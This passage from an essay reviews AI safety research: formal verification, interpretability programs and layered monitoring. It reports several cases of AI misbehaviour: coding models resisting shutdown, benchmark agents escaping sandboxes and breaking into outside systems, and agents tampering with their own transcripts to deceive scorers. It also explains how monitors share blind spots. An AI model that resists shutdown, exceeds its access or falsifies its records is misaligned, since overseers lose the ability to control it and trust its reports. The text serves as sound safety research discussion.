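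The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. An estimator that met this condition would solve much of the problem of generalizing from studied inputs. It would still need a description of the inputs people will send, which nobody can derive from a model's weights. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* accepts learning this description from samples. It argues that training may have shaped the model to fool its developers, but that nothing has shaped the data that way. This seems reasonable for ordinary users but less so for attackers, who choose their inputs to cause failures.

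Analyzing finished weights might not be enough, even with a perfect tool. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that someone studying its code would learn nothing more than they could from its inputs and outputs. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record structures in the weights as they form.

Paul Christiano, who returned to lead ARC in 2026, gives it roughly a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he uses GPT-5.6 to show how much work remains. Anyone can measure how often the model solves random math problems by testing it, but nobody can predict that rate by analyzing how the model works.

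### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a different kind of guarantee, which covers an AI system's effects on the world as well as its outputs. It has three components:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

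A proof about a network alone might show that a medical system never prescribes more than 50 mg of a drug. Showing that the dose won't injure the patient also requires a model of the patient.

Interpretability is optional in this scheme. The verifier can check each action that an AI system proposes, so the guarantee can hold even if nobody understands the system's network. The guarantee then needs general knowledge mostly about the world rather than the network.

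A proof is only as reliable as the world model behind it. If the world model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, then a proof that covers n steps justifies a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

For 1,000 steps, this is 99.9% if ε is one in a million but only 37% if ε is one in a thousand. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They also want the model to represent its own uncertainty. For example, it could cover a range of things people might do instead of predicting one.

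Engineers already write specifications for narrow systems, such as a robot that must not collide with anything. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this gets harder as systems become more general. A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the person and the situation. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases. The rule could instead forbid advice that the chatbot believes to be harmful, but verifying that requires a reliable way to read a model's beliefs. Interpretability would then be essential again, and existing lie detectors are far from reliable enough.

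### Whether anyone can specify harm

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the Perseverance Mars lander's software to rule out failures caused by software bugs, but they did not prove that the lander would reach the ground safely. According to an analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions.

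Dickson's main example is a machine that makes DNA and comes with a proof that its products are harmless. Predicting how a new virus affects people would require simulating a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes of simulated time. A reader replied that the proposals ask for something narrower, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. The reply is fair, and such a proof could be valuable. But it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list of pathogens, and that is when a developer would most want a general definition of harm.

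Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, arguing that even with a world model and a specification, someone still has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort studying specific threats directly. Young goes further in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, using information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as harm must be incomplete. That argument, if correct, rules out a complete specification of harm but not useful proofs about narrower properties. Young proposes enforcing safety limits physically, without relying on software.

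Advances in AI help with only part of this. Dalrymple and colleagues hoped that automated theorem proving would make verification much easier, and Dickson agreed that AI would probably help there. AI has since become much better at writing computer-checkable proofs. But Dickson expected the hardest problems to be modeling the world and writing the specification, where AI had shown less promise. Steve Omohundro, who has proposed similar guarantees with Max Tegmark, replied in a comment on Dickson's post that people should design systems so that their safety can be verified. This approach works best for systems with a narrow job. For a general assistant, a theorem prover can establish that an answer meets a specification, but not that the specification captures what people mean by harm.

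Better provers may also tighten the bounds on small networks, such as those that pick the largest number. But they can't find a short proof where none exists, so accumulating errors could remain a problem.

### What the results leave out

Among these results, the richest property researchers have proved over all of a trained model's inputs is how often a one-layer transformer correctly names the largest number in a short list. They have also estimated the probability of rare outputs in trained four-layer transformers, but only for a single token that follows a string of unrelated tokens. Wu and colleagues tested only untrained networks, with up to 12 hidden layers.

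None of this covers long answers, conversations, tool use or the prompts that people actually write. Wu and Hilton point out that formal properties can be broader than they seem. For example, one could define "writes buggy code" as "GPT-4 answers yes when asked whether the code has bugs". The property is then precise enough to estimate, but the estimate measures how often GPT-4 answers yes, and a model could lower it by writing bugs that GPT-4 misses.

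For now, guarantees are more practical for the systems around a model than for the model itself. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees for even some parts of a system leave people with less to control by other means. It also suggests extracting some of what a model has learned into ordinary code that people can verify. This won't work for everything a model has learned, just as a physicist could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one they use to recognize their mother.

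A proof that a test environment has no route to the internet would need no findings about the model inside it. But a proof about the intended configuration would not by itself have prevented the incidents in Anthropic's security tests, which involved a misconfiguration. Somebody also has to check that the system in use is the one the proof describes, as Dickson argues about physical machines.

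## The argument that safety needs general understanding

Some researchers think that safety will eventually depend on a general understanding of how models work, because findings tied to the inputs studied will run out when they matter most. Their argument has four premises:

1. The most dangerous behavior will occur in situations that nobody has studied.
2. Tools built and tested on narrow sets of inputs give no good reason for confidence in those situations.
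3. Black-box methods, which use only a model's inputs and outputs, fail there too.
4. Researchers can reach a general understanding of models before they need it.

The argument also assumes that people who had such an understanding could use it to predict what a model does in unstudied situations.

### The ambitious and pragmatic programs

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argues in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that AI models are grown more than they are built. Developers set the conditions of training but don't design the mechanisms that result, so they struggle to predict harmful behavior or rule it out. Amodei wants a kind of brain scan for models that would probably find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix what they found, and scan it again. They might also be able to block all jailbreaks systematically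 instead of discovering each one by trial.

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao gives two reasons for trying to understand neural networks fully. First, some hypotheses, such as that a model is secretly scheming, are hard to test from behavior. Gao compares behavioral experiments to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. A proper debugger shows what the program is doing and exposes wrong assumptions the programmer hadn't noticed making. Second, future systems will probably look very different from current ones, and people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing which changes will break it.

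The interpretability team at Google DeepMind used to aim for something similar. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues explain why they gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering. They now start from a real safety goal and choose a proxy task, a measurable stand-in that they can attempt on today's models. Success on a good proxy task would convince them that they had made progress on the real goal. They try the simplest methods first, including black-box ones.

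Their experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) helped change their minds. They spent much of 2024 on SAEs, partly on making them reconstruct activations more accurately, but couldn't tell how useful a given improvement was. They learned more from concrete tasks, such as the test in which SAE probes did worse than ordinary probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in the same direction. It used to focus mainly on a long-term effort to understand models fully. In December 2026, 20 months after Amodei's essay, Lindsey wrote that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalize.

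### Will the danger come from unstudied situations?

The 2026 incidents at Anthropic support this premise, because they arose in a kind of exercise that the company's earlier tests had left out. More generally, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott point out in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases.

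But a fault that appears in an unfamiliar situation can be one developers have seen before. Anthropic's audits had already found milder versions of the recklessness and biased reasoning behind its incidents. Nanda and colleagues also expect that if truly dangerous AI arrives soon, the first such systems will roughly resemble current language models. If most dangerous behavior appears in milder forms first, developers can look for those forms and gradually widen their tests.

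That strategy requires developers to judge the early warning signs correctly and to survive the first serious failure. Anthropic had early warning signs and underestimated them. The premise is therefore plausible, but it supports broader testing at least as much as deeper understanding.

### What narrow tools can promise

Gao writes that many pragmatic approaches "will definitely break at some point", and that their users are hoping they last long enough. The shutdown experiments are a small example. Gemini 2.5 Pro always complied once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority. According to Nanda and colleagues, Palisade Research later found that some of OpenAI's Codex coding models occasionally resisted shutdown even with this clarification. Although the explanation of Gemini's behavior was sound, the fix didn't fully transfer to Codex.

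"No good reason for confidence" is still too strong. Google's redesigned misuse probe kept catching attacks in documents far longer than most of its training examples. Its developers had measured this, so they had evidence about that particular shift. The premise seems right, or nearly right, for shifts that nobody has identified.

Critics of proxy tasks think that the pragmatic program makes this problem worse. Researchers build proxy tasks from current models and inputs, so a tool that exploits a quirk of those inputs can score as well as one that relies on something more lasting. If it also takes less effort, researchers will tend to keep it. In Huang and colleagues' price task, for example, a test on familiar prompts alone would have favored the probe, which then did much worse than the causal method on lira signs. If researchers chose tools this way for years, they could end up with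 tools tied to present distributions, having dropped slower work that would have explained more.

Nanda and colleagues recognize that a method can succeed on a proxy task and still fail at the real goal. For example, a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", would do very well on a benchmark of such admissions but miss strategic deception. They recommend regularly asking what would happen on a different distribution, and replacing a proxy task that no longer tracks the real goal. A proxy task can also test understanding directly, by having researchers predict the effect of an intervention before they try it. It can even simulate a future difficulty, such as working with a system too capable for people to check. Researchers could practice for this by showing a current model's outputs only to a weaker model and not reading them themselves.

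These replies answer much of the criticism, because scoring a proxy task on a held-out shift favors tools that transfer. But the task can't test transfer to a shift that its designers didn't think of, and Nanda and colleagues accept that they can rarely study the real goal directly. Barez and colleagues also list the fidelity of proxies as an open problem in the field.

### Layers of imperfect tools

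A pragmatist doesn't need any single tool to work everywhere. A developer can combine audits, probes, monitors that read the chain of thought, and limits on what a model can access. If they miss different problems, the combination misses less than any one alone. Amodei, too, says that progress in interpretability is not all-or-nothing, since each advance makes problems easier to find.

Unfamiliar situations weaken the case for layers because they can affect every layer at once. Suppose that 95% of dangerous actions are of familiar kinds, and that each of two monitors misses 1% of these. Each monitor misses half of the other 5%. Overall, each one misses 3.45% of dangerous actions. A developer who multiplied these rates would expect both monitors to miss only 0.12%. But even if their errors are independent within each group, the share that both miss is

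0.95 × 0.01² + 0.05 × 0.5² ≈ 1.26%

which is more than ten times as high. A third monitor of the same quality would lower it to about 0.63%. That is a real gain, though much smaller than the developer would expect from multiplying again. If half of all dangerous actions were unfamiliar, as the first premise suggests they might be, two monitors would miss about 12.5%. And if the monitors all missed the same unfamiliar actions, the third would add almost nothing.

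Monitors can share blind spots for several reasons, including common origins. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) reports that AI monitors are now the main oversight of agents that developers run internally, and that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. A monitor trained in much the same way as the agent may accept the same bad argument. monika_j and Hobbhahn propose that independent evaluators work inside the company and check specific claims, including that monitors cover every internal deployment and would detect an agent acting outside its authority.

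Layers can also depend on the same evidence. If two monitors read the same chain of thought, biased reasoning can mislead both, as it misled the monitor that accepted Claude Mythos 5's story about a simulation. A model's awareness that it is being evaluated could spoil every test in an audit at once. Training a model against its monitors' signals can also make them fail together, because it rewards the model for hiding whatever they detect. One reader of Gao's post thinks this limits how well the pragmatic approach can work, and that a full understanding might be harder to evade.

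Safety layers are more likely to fail independently if they depend on different things. A working block on network access, for example, doesn't depend on the model's internal states or output. For layers that do, the developer should run all of them on the same unfamiliar cases and count how many cases get past every layer, instead of multiplying the layers' separate error rates.

### Black-box methods in unfamiliar situations

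Amodei compares looking for deceit in a model's outward behavior to asking people whether they are terrorists. Their answers might tell you something, but you couldn't rely on them.

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is harder to fit into the argument. Agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into systems at Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts that OpenAI later said its current chain-of-thought monitor would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but the monitor wasn't running. OpenAI made this judgment in hindsight about one known incident, but it suggests that the problem was a missing monitor rather than a monitor that failed.

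The same incident also shows why written records are unreliable. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts. The agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found small-scale alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It caught this deception without looking at any activations, but it couldn't rule out that it had missed more skilful alterations.

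Henry argues that the investigators needed to see what the model was computing. According to Henry, neither METR's report nor OpenAI's mentions activations or interpretability, and by the time METR visited, nobody could query the main model involved. It is uncertain whether interpretability would have helped. Nanda and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing techniques struggle with large models, complex environments and long chains of thought, and the agents in this incident fit that description.

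The trend is stronger evidence for the premise than the incident is. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

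Black-box monitors can still watch what a model does. An agent that plans a break-in without stating its plan still has to send commands to carry it out, and a classifier can flag those commands without knowing what the agent was thinking. Monitoring actions helps less with harm that looks like ordinary work, such as a subtly misleading research summary. The premise is therefore better as a forecast about some kinds of harm than as a description of black-box methods in 2026. Even if the forecast comes true, it would justify reading activations, which probes already do without anyone fully understanding the model.

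### Can general understanding arrive in time?

In 2025, Amodei said he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Amodei also thought AI comparable to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he proposed export controls on chips partly to give interpretability another year or two. 2027 is now weeks away, and Anthropic's tools for reading activations are not yet reliable enough to be its main safeguard.

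Gao does not promise when full understanding will come and accepts that it may be impossible, but argues that it is worth trying because the payoff would be large and the field has made recent progress. In 2022, researchers found a circuit for completing "John gave a drink to" that had more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels. Gao's team can now explain behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the newer circuits come from models that the team trained from scratch to have few connections, and neurons picked at random from those models are much harder to interpret. Gao also reports that every existing technique scores zero on the field's strictest tests of understanding. Gao takes this as a sign that progress will be measurable, though it also shows that much remains to be done.

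Hendrycks and Hiscott think the goal itself is mistaken. They doubt that anyone could compress the behavior of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp without losing the rare cases that matter for safety. They also point to the field's record, including a 2023 study in which DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components behind one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components did worse when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would scale down mechanistic research and plan on the assumption that it won't succeed. They prefer to study patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems without tracking molecules. Steering vectors, one tool of this kind, also have problems with generality.

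*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, offers the most optimistic recent evidence. Many researchers turned to SAEs because they believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Cammarata argues that they misread the early evidence. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron "poles" (roughly, the positive and negative sides of each neuron) had one main function. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, though it used a different model and weaker tools. Cammarata presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says that the percentage depends on what counts as one function.

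If Cammarata is right, researchers can study a network's own neurons and skip the difficult step of untangling them. They would still have to work out how the neurons combine on inputs nobody has tried. One of the essay's examples shows that even a label for a single neuron can be too narrow. The neuron first responded to the letters "iy". During training it came to respond to "diy" as well, and eventually to "do it yourself", where those two letters never appear together.

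### What full understanding would allow people to predict

The forum post *the limited upside of interpretability* argues that even if researchers understood a model's mechanisms, they might not be able to predict its behavior, because the most efficient way to find out what a complex agent does in an environment may be to run it there. Simplified models of the agent might still make reliable but limited predictions about unfamiliar situations.

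Safety might need only limited predictions, but even these can be hard to establish. A chess player can't predict a strong engine's moves but can predict that it will try to win. Similarly, developers might not need to know what a model will write if they could establish that it won't work against its users. That is a claim that something is absent, and as another reader replied to Gao, making it with certainty requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates it, which requires mastering nearly all of the model's detail. The reader used to be more hopeful that good heuristic arguments could replace certainty, but now thinks this is hard in practice too, partly because networks can compensate when a component is disabled. The reader also asks why anyone would call a program that settled for such arguments ambitious rather than pragmatic.

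Jacob Steinhardt's *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training an AI assistant on a task that requires knowledge of another model's internals, such as predicting that model's behavior from its activations. In the version Steinhardt describes, one part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and another answers questions using only that list. People can read the list and test many of the answers. The assistant could understand far more of the model than a person can hold in mind, and more data and computing power should improve it.

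This answers the complaint that a model is too large for anyone to understand, but the problem of generality remains because the assistant learns from particular pairs of activations and outputs, at first from ordinary web text. Its answers about a long and strange agent transcript would be as uncertain as those of a natural language autoencoder, unless someone had tested it on similar transcripts. But Steinhardt's training task is prediction, so researchers could test the assumption behind the argument for general understanding by leaving whole kinds of situations out of training and measuring how well the assistant predicts behavior in them.

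### Has understanding made models safer?

Barez and colleagues try to answer this question in their November 2026 survey of interpretability for safety. They write that it is "not clear" whether current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that behavioral methods handle poorly. They treat mechanistic interpretability as one methodology among many and say it could do harm, because partial understanding can create false confidence, tools can fail after deployment, attackers can exploit what researchers learn, and the work takes resources from other approaches.

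Defenders of interpretability research can point to practical results. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts describes a 2013 method that helped its inventors find a record-setting image classifier, and later discoveries that led to better network designs. These results show that studying a network's internals can be useful, but they are mostly improvements in performance.

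The clearest benefits for safety have come from partial knowledge. Anthropic needed only one steering vector to show that Claude Sonnet 4.5's perfect test results were misleading, and Google's misuse probes work without a complete account of Gemini. Pragmatists can fairly cite these successes as a reason to keep building such tools, but the successes are weak evidence against the ambitious program because nobody yet has a general understanding of a frontier model to compare them with.
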